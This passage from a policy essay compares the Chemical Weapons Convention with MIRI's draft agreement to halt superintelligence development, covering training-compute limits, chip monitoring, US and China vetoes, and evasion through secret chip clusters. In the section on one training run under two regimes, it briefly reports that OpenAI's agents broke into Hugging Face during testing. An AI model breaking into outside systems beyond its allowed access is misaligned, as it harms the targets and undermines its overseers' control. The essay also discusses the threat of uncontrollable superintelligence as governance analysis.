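Congress weakened this equality in 1998, when it passed the law that put the convention into effect in the United States. The law allows the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives no member that right. The law also bars inspectors from sending samples abroad, so any analysis has to be done inside the country. Nobody has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to refuse one, but other governments can cite the American law if they want a similar exemption. A legislature could weaken an AI treaty in the same way by accepting the common limits and then letting its government turn inspectors away from military laboratories.

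Some members have also used chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. UN and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a military nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

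Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end the joint investigation in Syria. It had no veto in the OPCW, whose members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Three years later they suspended Syria's voting rights. The suspension was a mild punishment, but an agency whose sponsors could each block a decision probably could not have imposed it.

The convention has been worthwhile despite these violations. It eliminated tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents, and the later attacks used small amounts. An AI treaty might not survive comparable cheating. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

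### Why the sponsors accepted equality

The superpowers could give up chemical weapons without losing much military strength. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can fight through a gas attack, the wind can blow gas back over the side that released it, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter a serious attack. Both also had reasons to disarm without a treaty. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of the old American stockpile, and some of the munitions were leaking. A treaty let the United States get something in return for destroying weapons it already planned to destroy.

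Inspection was also practical, because a factory that makes nerve agents needs particular chemicals and equipment and leaves traces that a laboratory can detect. By contrast, the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors. It has applied equally to all its members since 1975, yet the Soviet Union, one of its original sponsors, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, comes close to meeting only the last of these conditions. Washington and Beijing both regard the technology as central to military and economic power, and neither has a substitute for it in the way that nuclear weapons were a substitute for gas. Some industry leaders, including Amodei, want to slow development, but neither government has agreed to do so.

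Inspectors verifying an AI halt would in some ways have an easier job than the OPCW's. Scher and colleagues point out that satellites can spot a data centre with more than 10,000 H100-class chips by its size, heat and power lines, while a nerve-agent plant can look like a pesticide factory. But the inspectors' job would get harder as the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas sarin has not become much easier to make in the past few decades.

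The sponsors might still accept limits if they saw superintelligence as a threat to themselves, since a weapon that nobody can control is worth less to its owner than nerve gas. Abecassis, who helped draft the AI agreement, therefore presents it as a defensive alliance, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison works only if both governments believe in the threat. If one of them thinks it could control a superintelligence, it will see the agreement as a demand to give up the most valuable technology ever made.

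### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, which published the draft in November 2025. The draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely. The same limits would apply to the United States, China and every other member. In the table, one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

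| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Report the code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical systems |
| Further training of older models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
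| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, took about three times as many operations as the limit allows, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 500 times as many. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit.

The limit on clusters supports the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, which is optimistic, an unmonitored cluster of that size would reach the lower training limit of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. (The earlier calculations assumed less than half that speed because they used higher-precision arithmetic.)

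Better methods would soon make these numbers out of date. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, training that took those 16 chips two years would take them 27 days three years later. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

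The draft therefore also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would ban some of this research and supervise the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research, but they could keep working on specific applications such as drug discovery.

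### Finding the chips and watching the researchers

Members would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, register them and move them to monitored sites where necessary. The owners would keep their chips. Inspectors would start by working on site, using cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. They could also require slower cables between chips, which would let a company serve its customers but hamper a large training run, because training a model needs much faster connections than running one. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

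New chips would be monitored from the factory to the data centre. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says this is feasible because most AI chips pass through a few companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Outside the monitored sites, the coalition would depend on national intelligence services, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Members would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.

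Research is harder to watch because it can take place on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues hope that the small number of experts will make monitoring easier. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft cites a centre set up in 1994 that found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists. Many AI researchers would also need new jobs, and an unemployed expert might be tempted by a secret project.

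### Equal limits, unequal votes

Although its limits apply to everyone, the draft gives the United States and China far more control than other members. They would be the only members of the Executive Council at first, though it could admit others later. The council makes decisions by consensus, so each country would have a veto. Their inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs everywhere. A Brazilian university would need permission from both countries for such a run, but Brazil would have no inspector in an American laboratory. Other members could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them.

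Unlike the sponsors of a full condominium, the two governments would have to obey the rules they made. India would have less reason to complain about falling further behind, because the leading countries would have stopped too, but just as much reason to complain about having no vote.

The vetoes also weaken the challenge inspections. Under the CWC, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object. Under the AI draft it needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of a suspicious site at home. The draft also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres. These provisions would make it easier for the two governments to sign, but would also be the easiest way to bring back an exemption.

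Members would generally not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A country that joined would get supervised access to chips and existing AI. It could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its larger clusters.

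### One training run under two regimes

Suppose an American laboratory with 100,000 H100s plans a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's upper limit. At the draft's assumed speed, the run would pass the limit in less than three hours and finish in about 12 days.

Under the draft, the chips would be at a monitored site, and the laboratory could not legally start the training run. If it tried anyway without telling Washington, inspectors should notice the unusual activity, and the American government would have to stop it. Both would need to react within hours. The formal dispute procedure allows 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, by which time the run would be more than 40 percent complete. On-site inspectors, slow cables and switches that can disable the chips would therefore matter much more than the complaints procedure.

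If the American government wanted the run, it could expel the inspectors and veto any finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft would still let China act on credible evidence, including by sabotage or a military strike, and the council would review the action only afterwards. The agreement would then rely on the same threat as MAIM, but China would have a clearly defined limit to cite and an early warning, since expelling inspectors is hard to hide.

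A regime that exempted the laboratory would not require it to tell the agency anything. The agency would stop a South Korean company from carrying out the same run but would have no right to ask about the American run. Chinese spies might notice the activity, but they would not know whether it was ordinary product development or a bid for superintelligence. After 12 days the laboratory would have a new model, and other countries would have to trust the laboratory to test it safely.

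The draft does much better in this example because it allows someone to intervene before the model exists, but it would do less about existing models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, and a halt on training would not by itself prevent such tests. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if existing models could cause catastrophes or do much of AI research, governments would need more invasive controls on how people run them. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously that capable, but a later agreement would probably have to cover more than training.

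### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They think a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify these losses, and point out that nuclear regulators require precautions against far smaller risks. The draft would preserve existing models and much of the research on particular uses.

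People who think the risk is much lower than 10 percent will find this argument unconvincing. The draft cites a survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most therefore gave a lower figure. Also, a halt only postpones the danger unless researchers use the time to reduce it.

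Critics who accept the danger may want a shorter pause, so that more capable AI can help with the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help might be impossible to control, and that weaker ones might not be able to solve the problem. They agree that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but want an agreement that could last longer in case five years is not enough. Preparing for a longer halt seems reasonable, though one designed to last for decades gives the sponsors many more chances to change their minds.

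### Who would control the controllers?

Monitored data centres and lists of AI researchers could also help a dictator. Scher and colleagues admit this but think the current path is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. The agreement would prevent that and give governments time to prepare.

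Their argument is strong against an unrestricted race but weaker against other forms of oversight, such as the September call from Finland and Norway, which would not put two governments permanently in charge. The draft mentions safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency, but leaves their design mostly to the countries that would apply them. A Chinese researcher who reported a secret laboratory would need a lot of trust in an organisation where China had a veto.

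### Secret clusters and sudden withdrawal

Smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China, according to Scher and colleagues. If someone gathered 100,000 of them at one site, satellites would probably find the site. But groups of 100 chips would be much harder to find, and each group could perform 10²⁴ operations in about four months. As with the Soviet chemical stocks, inspectors could confirm that every declared chip was being used within the rules without knowing how many chips were undeclared.

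Scher and colleagues reply that a secret project would still need suppliers, electricity and skilled staff, any of which could reveal it, though they do not claim that every project would be detected. They accept that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret foreign project and leaving the agreement to build a superintelligence of their own. They also say that new methods needing far fewer chips could make the draft unenforceable.

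An open breach could be just as hard to stop, since data centres would remain in place. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and monitor them. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. The switches would be much more convincing than a promise, but each government would have to be sure that neither the other nor a hacker would use them without cause.

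### Getting there in stages

Nobody involved in the draft expects governments to adopt it soon. MIRI answers the objection about political will by arguing that many policies seem impossible until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them possible. It suggests that the two governments could start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels, tell each other about major training runs in advance, and test inspection methods before agreeing to limits.

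Chemical disarmament began in roughly this way. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on their chemical weapons stocks in December 1989, six months before they agreed to destroy any, and also tried out inspections. By early December 2026, the United States and China had promised to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither had agreed to notify the other before a large training run.
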